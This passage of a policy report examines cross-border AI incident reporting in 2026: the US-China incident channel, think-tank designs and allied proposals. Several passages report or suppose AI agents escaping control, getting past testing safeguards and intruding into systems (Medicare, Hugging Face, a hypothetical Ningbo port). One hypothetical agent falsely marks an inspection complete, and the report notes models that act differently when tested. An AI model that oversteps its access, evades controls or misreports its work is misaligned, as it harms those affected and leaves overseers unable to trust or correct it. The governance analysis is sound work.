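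Critics of harmonisation also worry that governments will settle on the narrowest definition, because everybody already accepts it. New York's experience supports this concern. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 covered the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was injured, when the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final 2026 version uses California's narrower definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York did keep its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days.

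Governments can limit the damage by sharing a form while keeping their own rules on which incidents must be reported. The European Commission could keep requiring reports of thefts that hurt nobody, and mark on the common form that American states did not require them. The equivalence clauses in California and New York are another safeguard, because they bar either state from recognising a weaker federal rule. This matters because Congress could still override state laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that, despite a presidential order of December 2025, state AI laws generally stand unless Congress acts.

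Companies also fear that a report to one government will reach all the others, including authorities that can fine them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal questions whether this will hold in practice. New York exempts reports from its freedom-of-information law, including those that the state office forwards to another government body, but this protection has no force in a foreign court.

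Graded access would help more, especially if the company could see before filing which authorities would receive the technical account and which only a short notice. Some companies would still report less than they know, but they can do that today, and a government might catch them by comparing the notice with reports from victims.

Which governments take part matters more than how the form is designed. EU governments already share courts and secrecy rules, so automatic forwarding among them is realistic. The San Francisco company might also accept a portal run jointly by the EU and the US. It would be much less willing to describe how a thief got past its defences if the form went automatically to the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer would feel the same about the US government.

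## The United States and China: from hotline proposals to the 2026 incident channel

American and Chinese developers would be reluctant to report to each other's governments, so any exchange of incident reports between the two countries has to go through the two governments, which can decide how much of a company's account to pass on. In September 2026 the governments agreed to set up a channel for this. By early December they had publicly stated its purpose, but not who would answer it or what would count as an incident.

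### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

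Three weeks after Geneva, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, argued for a more practical arrangement. It gives two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous weapon or vehicle malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that its behavior is unintentional. In the other, China learns that an AI system from a third country's leading laboratory is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to act together.

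A single hotline would suit an out-of-control drone better than a strange model in a third country. One military can warn another about the drone in a single sentence. To stop the model, the two governments would need technical staff who understood it and the cooperation of the third country's government, which the hotline wouldn't include.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether it could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. By that standard the result was still procedural, since the two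 sides had agreed only to talk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first talks took place about eighteen weeks later.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry described this part of the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

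Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents at the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that the talks had left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. But Bessent had already told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line", according to the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix TV (2026). The newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that he also hoped for a common view of the main risks, such as agents that escape control.

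Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described a summit without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the incident channel late on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day.

Wang Zhiyuan's commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), suggests another reason for the agreement. It retells a CNN story of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot that spring, during the war with Iran, to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot's report wrongly described the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's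 foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

Wang notes that the New York talks began two days after the CNN story, but concedes that neither government has connected the two. The story cannot explain why the talks took place, because the leaders had agreed on a dialogue in May, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that officials were planning the September meeting by July. At most, the near miss may have helped build support for an incident line.

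### One agreement in two vocabularies

Each government published its own summary. The White House included its summary in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both summaries side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
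| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. The difference need not matter, since both governments mean AI in general. Elsewhere, though, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. If a fairly simple American program that sorts airport baggage failed in Guangzhou, an official in Washington who preferred not to report it could argue that the program was not "super intelligence".

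The word "incident" is a bigger problem, since neither summary defines it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what the two sides would tell each other. American agencies' October definition of a "super intelligence control incident" could fill the gap, but there is no public sign that China has accepted it.

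The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That arrangement might better suit a case like the cargo ship, in which the AI made a mistake but the danger came from a military operation. Neither summary explains which of these cases would go to the military arrangement and which to the AI channel.

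### How earlier lines fared

The two countries already had a Beijing-Washington hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Karson and Koh describe a poor record for both in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on the hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China left the defence link dormant in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

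The equipment did not fail in any of these cases. In 2022 China left the defence link formally in place but cancelled several related military dialogues in protest, which made the link practically useless. Chinese leaders were angry each time, and silence was a way to show it. A faster line with better experts would not remove that incentive. Karson and Koh chose these four cases to argue for a new channel and do not count the calls that went through, so we can't tell from these cases how often the lines work in calmer times.

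The defence link is also slow, because either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. In that time, an AI agent could enter a bank's systems, do damage and leave.

A cyber arrangement from 2015 is a closer precedent. On 25 September 2015, also during a state visit by Xi, he and President Barack Obama agreed that each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. They promised not to knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer. They also set up a ministerial dialogue, with a hotline for problems in answering requests. Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one, which met once.

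The 2015 arrangement faded after a change of president, without a crisis like those that stopped communication on the other lines. It included a promise to answer questions, and neither summary of the 2026 agreement mentions one.

### The design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Karson and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They published their provisional design between the May and September summits, as a preview of a longer report. It rests on seven principles:

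- **Two members.** The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and a larger group would bring more competing agendas.
- **Narrow scope and regular use.** The channel carries only technical information about incidents, and staff keep it in working order with routine exchanges.
- **Communication only.** Taking part is voluntary, creates no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage.
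- **Shared risks.** The subjects are malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders.
- **Formal recognition.** Both governments commit staff and money, and agree on how to renew the arrangement.
- **Civilian hosts.** Military bodies are more likely to break off contact in a political dispute.
- **Room to grow.** The two sides can later widen the scope or admit others.

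The State Department might lead for the United States, with technical help from CAISI. The department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about weapons, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could be the department's counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models and assesses them before release. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead instead, which would put American officials in direct contact with people who understand the models.

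The actual dialogue has so far gone through economic officials instead. Bessent runs the US Treasury, He Lifeng handles trade for China, and the Chinese commerce ministry places the talks inside the trade mechanism. This arrangement regularly brings AI issues before powerful officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the discussion of incidents. Neither the Treasury nor the commerce ministry would normally have anyone who could read an AI agent's logs at night. A defence official is designing the American reporting process, so the reports might not come from a civilian office either.

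Karson and Koh propose three tiers to govern when and how each side uses the channel, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Presumably, routine exchanges would need few formalities, a specific event would call for prompt notice, and a live emergency would call for close contact while both sides contained it. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds as if a government were answering to a regulator.

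Their definition of an incident covers only a malfunction, misuse or unexpected behavior that endangers life or property so badly that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics and the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed would not qualify, and the intrusion at Hugging Face probably wouldn't either. Officials who applied this definition strictly might have had no notice to send in 2026, so the routine exchanges would have to keep the channel in use.

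The exclusions are harder to apply. Karson and Koh would keep attribution, intelligence and hostile acts by states out of the channel, and send "clearly adversarial" incidents elsewhere. This makes political sense, because officials would stop answering a line that mostly carried accusations. But in the first hours, the government under attack often cannot tell whether another state is responsible, which is when it most needs to ask. The two sides could agree not to treat questions sent through the channel as accusations, or answers as admissions of liability.

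Karson and Koh acknowledge that both governments also know too little about incidents at home. They would build the channel anyway, since waiting for complete national reporting could take too long. The US government probably knows less than China's, because China's reporting deadlines are law and the White House's demand is not. Chinese notices could still be delayed, because officials might have to check them against secrecy law and the draft export controls before sending them.

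### What each government wants

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) shows that the channel was still a plan then.

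The American reluctance comes from Trump himself. In September, he agreed to the alert system but said he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. An incident line fits this position quite well because it does not limit what American companies may build.

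China's interest seems to have grown during the spring, when Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for keeping China out, but later worried that American firms could have such tools while Chinese telecoms and transport networks remained vulnerable. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want agreed practices on misuse and crisis communication. It is also a version of the security dilemma, since a model that American companies use to find and repair flaws looks like a weapon to Beijing.

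China was already preparing for AI emergencies at home. Karson and Koh point out that its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Xi Jinping has also warned of "technological loss of control". Early warnings from abroad could be useful to a government with such a plan.

Chinese reservations are mostly about who sets the terms. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, that the new arrangement seemed closer to the American approach, with its limited focus on safety and alerts, than to China's broader and more multilateral one. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026), but he did not say whether China's position had changed.

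Wang Zhiyuan says more bluntly that it is still unsettled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. He expects China to insist on reciprocity so that Washington cannot define the threshold alone. Asia Times reported that other Chinese commentators suspected the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more hopeful. He saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

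Reciprocity is more realistic than it was, because both countries now have developers whose agents could cause trouble in the other. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

### Should criteria or practice come first?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche doubts that a line is enough. According to EconoTimes's summary of the argument, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication.

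Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, proposes "selective sharing" in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The United States and China would exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, without first negotiating what each must disclose. They could begin with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests technical exchanges on how to build test environments that keep a model contained, and how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

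Chan's approach looks like the better way to start, and the Hugging Face intrusion in the summer of 2026 is a good test case. Officials from both countries could take the published timeline, mark when each would have sent a notice, and compare their answers. If the Americans chose 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own agents, and the Chinese chose 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed an unidentified intruder, they would have found a real disagreement without revealing any secrets. A few such exercises might produce better criteria than abstract negotiation.

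LaRoche's objection still applies to the first real emergency, which may come before the exercises finish. A short provisional list of incidents that require notification would help. The two governments could agree to notify each other if someone steals a frontier model, or if an agent based in one country disrupts an essential service in the other, and negotiate the other cases later.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, prefers AI standards and guidelines to arms control. He thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data for arms control negotiations. They could set up an incident channel without settling whether to treat AI as an arms control issue, and the channel could supply some of the missing data.

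### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Sheehan had hoped that the November round would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and create a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both goals were feasible.

The published accounts do not show that either happened. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the Chinese account does not mention the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch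 a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not report any progress on the channel either.

The leaders discussed AI in November, as both governments had promised. Neither government has publicly described a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials also held one. There is no public information on who staffs the channel, which incidents qualify, how soon a notice must follow, or what the recipient should do with it. Officials may have settled some of this in private. They would have good reason to keep telephone numbers and duty rosters secret, but much less reason to hide the reporting threshold, because developers in both countries need to know it.

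Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce more.

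### An agent at the port of Ningbo

Suppose a company in Seattle is training an AI agent to find cheap freight. At 21:00 on a Tuesday in Beijing, which is 6:00 in Seattle, the agent breaks into the system that assigns lorries their time slots at the port of Ningbo. The port is one of the world's busiest for containers, and the Chinese navy's eastern fleet has its headquarters in the same city. The agent reserves every slot for the next day to see how prices change, and traffic through the port's gates stops.

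In both versions below, the company notices at 22:30 and shuts the agent down at 2:00. Only the notice differs.

| Beijing time | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 22:30 | Port engineers trace the bookings to rented servers in Oregon | The same; the company calls a federal official |
| Wednesday 0:30 | Security officials see a skilled intrusion from American servers, close to a naval base | The same |
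| 1:00 | They block traffic from American data centres and alert the fleet | Washington sends word that a company's agent is responsible, that nobody ordered the intrusion and that it will end at 2:00; it attaches the addresses the agent used |
| 2:00 | The intrusion ends without explanation, as if the attacker had finished | The intrusion ends on time, and the port uses the addresses to find and cancel the false bookings |
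| 8:00 | Investigators are searching other ports for the same intruder | The gates are open |
| Friday | The company publishes an explanation that many Chinese officials doubt | Chinese officials ask for the agent's logs |

The notice can help even if it only partly convinces Chinese officials. For example, they might start with a 30% suspicion of a deliberate attack. They might also think an American government would send a notice 80% of the time after a real accident, and a false notice 40% of the time if it were behind an attack. The notice would then lower their suspicion to (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 18%. The promised shutdown adds evidence they can check themselves. If an accidental intrusion would end on time in 90% of cases and a deliberate one in only 25%, seeing it end on time would lower their suspicion to about 6%.

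The numbers are invented, but the same calculation shows that once both sides expect notices, the lack of one is evidence of an attack. If no message comes, the suspicion of an attack rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 56%. A channel could therefore make an unreported accident more dangerous than it would be without one, unless both governments remember how often developers fail to notice what their agents are doing.

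If the Seattle company were as slow to notice as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach, Washington would have nothing to send on Tuesday night. Chinese officials could still use the channel to ask whether any American developer recognised the addresses in Oregon, and federal officials could ask the few companies likely to know. The 2015 cyber arrangement provided for such requests, but Bessent has so far mentioned only alerts.

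## A group of allies or every country: the proposals of autumn 2026

The channel between the United States and China would carry warnings to only two governments. That same autumn, other governments proposed wider arrangements, which differ mainly in who may join and what members would share.

| Proposal | Who may join | What members would share | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
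| Leaders' call, 21 September | Leaders of any country | Reports of serious safety incidents | 22 countries and the European Commission had signed by late October |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | Any interested country, in small groups | Serious failures and near misses, including those that users find | No public sign of a launch |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Governments, companies and civil society groups | Alerts about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of them | Nine governments had signed by 10 November |
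| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Probably the G20 first | Risks and incidents, with the recipient still open | Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 |

### The leaders' call of 21 September

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the time of the UN General Assembly. Twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, partly in response to AI systems that had recently got past testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission.

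They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want UN member states to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. They also want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and become more transparent, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

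The call contains nothing more on incident sharing. "Shared reporting" could mean that governments pass reports to one another, that they publish them, or only that companies everywhere fill in the same form. The leaders did not define a serious incident or name an office to receive reports.

The signatories, which include Iceland, Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, are too varied to be an alliance. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign at the launch, so most of the signatories could offer reports from users of frontier AI but few from its developers. The US government was unlikely to supply developers' reports soon, since Donald Trump called AI safety warnings a hoax at the UN that week, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

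A Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, was more hopeful. Three days after the call, he argued that countries with different rules could still find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

### Singapore's pilot

In September, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime similar to aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong based a proposal on one part of this comparison on 28 October, at the virtual meeting that Norway and Finland held for the countries behind the call.

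Wong argued mainly that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments, businesses and other users also run into serious failures. Some of these are near misses that no law requires anyone to report. Suppose an AI agent schedules lift repairs for a housing block in Singapore and marks a brake inspection as complete when it has only booked one. A technician notices before the lift goes back into service. The developer's records show a completed task, so only the building's managers know that anything went wrong. If they reported it, a housing company in Helsinki could check its own lifts.

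According to AsiaOne, countries in the pilot would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, test it, and find out what goes wrong in practice before considering a wider framework. Small groups of interested countries from different regions would lead the work and build on existing efforts where they could.

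According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), joining the pilot and adopting its results would both be voluntary, and Wong wanted the exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial concerns.

Reports from users would also ease the free-riding problem, since countries without developers could supply them. But the building's managers in Singapore can't explain why the agent confused a booking with an inspection. The pilot project would need a way to ask the developer, and Wong's published remarks don't include one or specify who would hold the reports. Companies in Singapore might want a neutral go-between, like NASA for American pilots, before they admit to a near miss.

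Finland and Norway responded cautiously. In a joint statement, they said experts from interested countries would follow up on the meeting by considering ways to improve AI safety and security. EconoTimes notes that they gave no timetable and did not say anyone had accepted the pilot.

By early December there was still no public sign that the pilot had begun, though the two hosts had kept working on the subject. Norway and Britain issued a joint statement on 12 November about closer cooperation, including on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the UN summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

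Wong's step-by-step approach is sensible, but agreeing on categories could take a long time if every country wants its own. Three or four countries could start with a provisional list and each use it to classify ten real near misses. They would soon find out which categories nobody can apply.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together around 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some of them online. He said afterwards they had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

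The list of signatories changed within a day. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's version from the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies.

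The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The alerts would cover serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". Companies could alert governments or other companies, and governments could alert one another.

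The actual commitments are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about them. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government that signed could decide a year later that no mechanism was needed without breaking its commitment.

The promise on whistleblowers is firmer. Governments commit to offering secure, confidential channels where employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. Such a channel might have helped the OpenAI team that noticed the escaping agents weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But the United States has not signed, so an employee in San Francisco would have to approach a foreign government, which might break American law or an employment contract.

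Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, considers the declaration weak. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta signed. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, and they could alert France or Canada about an incident without waiting for the US government to pass on a report. No other proposal of the autumn offers a way around the US government's absence, though a company that depends on that government might still ask its permission first.

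Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have signed both the September call and the Paris Call. Singapore has not signed the Paris Call. The lift inspection in Singapore would easily fit Wong's pilot, but it would fall under the Paris Call only if officials saw it as an early sign of serious harm.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes it as a compact on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

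Disclosure could mean a public notice, a company's report to its own regulator, or a notification from one government to another, and only the last would be a new form of international sharing.

The G20's advantage is that its members include the United States, China, India and Brazil. But it works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text. Trump might accept a promise to exchange incident notices despite his opposition to global AI rules, since he has already agreed to a channel with China.

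Britain has a weakness of its own as sponsor. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain might therefore ask other governments to disclose the kinds of incident that British companies have no specific duty to report.

### Who heard about the encryption weaknesses

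On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, in separate tests, their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is a recent example of how companies and governments divide up dangerous information, although it involved a discovery rather than an accident.

| Who | What they are known to have received |
|---|---|
| US government | Notice from both companies before the public announcement |
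| Britain's cybersecurity agency | A briefing from the US government, enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| Everyone else | News that the weaknesses exist, without the names of the algorithms or the methods |

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum encryption, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to complete their move to those standards in the first half of 2027. They are keeping their methods secret, presumably because an attacker could use them long before most organisations have replaced their encryption.

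On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A bank in Jakarta had no such advice until at least three days later, and even then could not tell which of its systems to replace first.

Britain is the only foreign government publicly known to have been briefed, though others may have been briefed privately. There is no public sign that France, Japan or Norway were told early. Both companies had signed the Paris Call four weeks earlier, and a flaw in widely used encryption could well be a "precursor signal of serious harm". But the companies went to their own government, which chose to brief one of its closest allies.

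The case partly supports restricted sharing, because secrecy about the attack method did not prevent a useful public warning. Everyone can follow the advice to adopt post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack works. Britain's confirmation also made the warning more credible than it would have been on the companies' word alone.

But a vague warning can cause alarm and distrust. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people had to learn from the Financial Times that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Governments outside the group may also suspect that those inside it can now read some of their messages. They have no way to check, and China would be unlikely to believe a British assurance.

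The case is poor evidence of how companies would handle an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI knew what they had found, could take credit for it, and had time to plan the announcement. None of this was true when OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal.

### Nine members or 193

Supporters of a small group argue that its members can share more detail, act faster and keep secrets better. Supporters of universal membership argue that a faulty product can do harm anywhere, that poorer countries should not have to follow rules they did not help make, and that rival countries are less likely to panic over an event they have heard about.

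Adding countries to a group improves its coverage but makes leaks more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fault causes trouble in five of the UN's 193 member states, with every state equally likely to be affected, and each member of a group has a 1% chance of leaking its reports in a given year, independently of the others.

| Size of the group | Chance that at least one member is affected | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
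|---|---|---|
| 9, like the Paris Call | 21% | 9% |
| 22, like the September call | 46% | 20% |
| 193, all UN members | 100% | 86% |

The real figures would differ. AI products are most common in large, rich countries, so Britain, France and Japan would see more than their share of faults. The chance of misusing the reports would also be far higher than 1% for some governments. Even so, no single group size does well at both finding faults and preventing misuse.

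The strongest objection to a small group is that the people in danger may live outside it. Members are free to publish a warning at any time, but a busy official in Ottawa may not get around to it, or may not know that warehouses in Hanoi use the same software. Requiring members to publish a short notice whenever a product involved in an incident is also sold outside the group would help much more than relying on them to volunteer warnings.

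A small group can also shrink without notice. In June, the US government had Anthropic restrict foreign nationals' access to some of its most advanced models, which worried European governments, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). Allies that have to negotiate for access to the models can't assume they will see the incident reports.

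Universal membership faces the opposite objection, that nobody will send anything sensitive to a list that includes hostile states. The UN's directory of cyber contacts seems to confirm this, because states accepted it only after reducing it to names and addresses. Defenders of universal membership can answer that many warnings contain no secrets. A warning to stop using version 4.2 of a system, for example, is as useful to North Korea as to France and gives neither government a weapon.

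Telling everyone about a fault works for most products, but it works less well when the warning itself reveals dangerous information. If a government announced that a public model could help people make a particular poison, some readers would try it right away. In such a case, the government would do better to tell the developer and a few others first, and everyone else once the model is fixed.

The need for legitimacy and the risk of misunderstanding are weaker arguments for sharing every report with every state. Governments may distrust an exchange they had no say in designing, but they could help write its rules without reading every report. If a state mistakes an accident for an attack, other governments can correct it using a contact list or a direct line.

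### Four designs in between

Governments could use tiers of access instead of sharing everything with a single group. All members would belong to the same network but see different amounts of detail, according to rules they agree beforehand. The Traffic Light Protocol already does something similar for individual messages. The difficulty is deciding which countries belong in which tier. Countries in the lowest tier would resent staying there permanently, so they would need a way to move up, for example by training staff and showing that they can keep a report confidential.

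A small group that publishes summaries is easier to start, since only its members have to agree. The nine governments in the Paris Call could begin with one shared form and a web page. Outsiders would depend on the group to decide what to publish and would have no right to ask questions.

Regional hubs would suit governments with few AI specialists. A hub could translate notices, know which products are common in the region and keep one official on call at night for ten countries. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states signed the September call at its launch, so a hub there is plausible, although nobody has announced one.

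South-East Asia is another candidate for a hub. According to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has argued that the regional association ASEAN needs institutions to sustain AI governance. However, each hub adds a step, and if one closes for a holiday, reports are delayed across the whole region.

Separate groups could also start now and merge later, which is roughly what Wong means by connecting different efforts. This avoids a long negotiation at the start. But if the Paris governments record "AI control incidents" while Singapore's group records "serious failures", somebody will have to re-sort every report before the two collections can merge. Also, if Canada supplied a report on condition that only nine governments would see it, the nine would need Canada's consent to show it to a tenth. New members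 might therefore see only reports filed after they joined.

### Spoiled prawns in six versions

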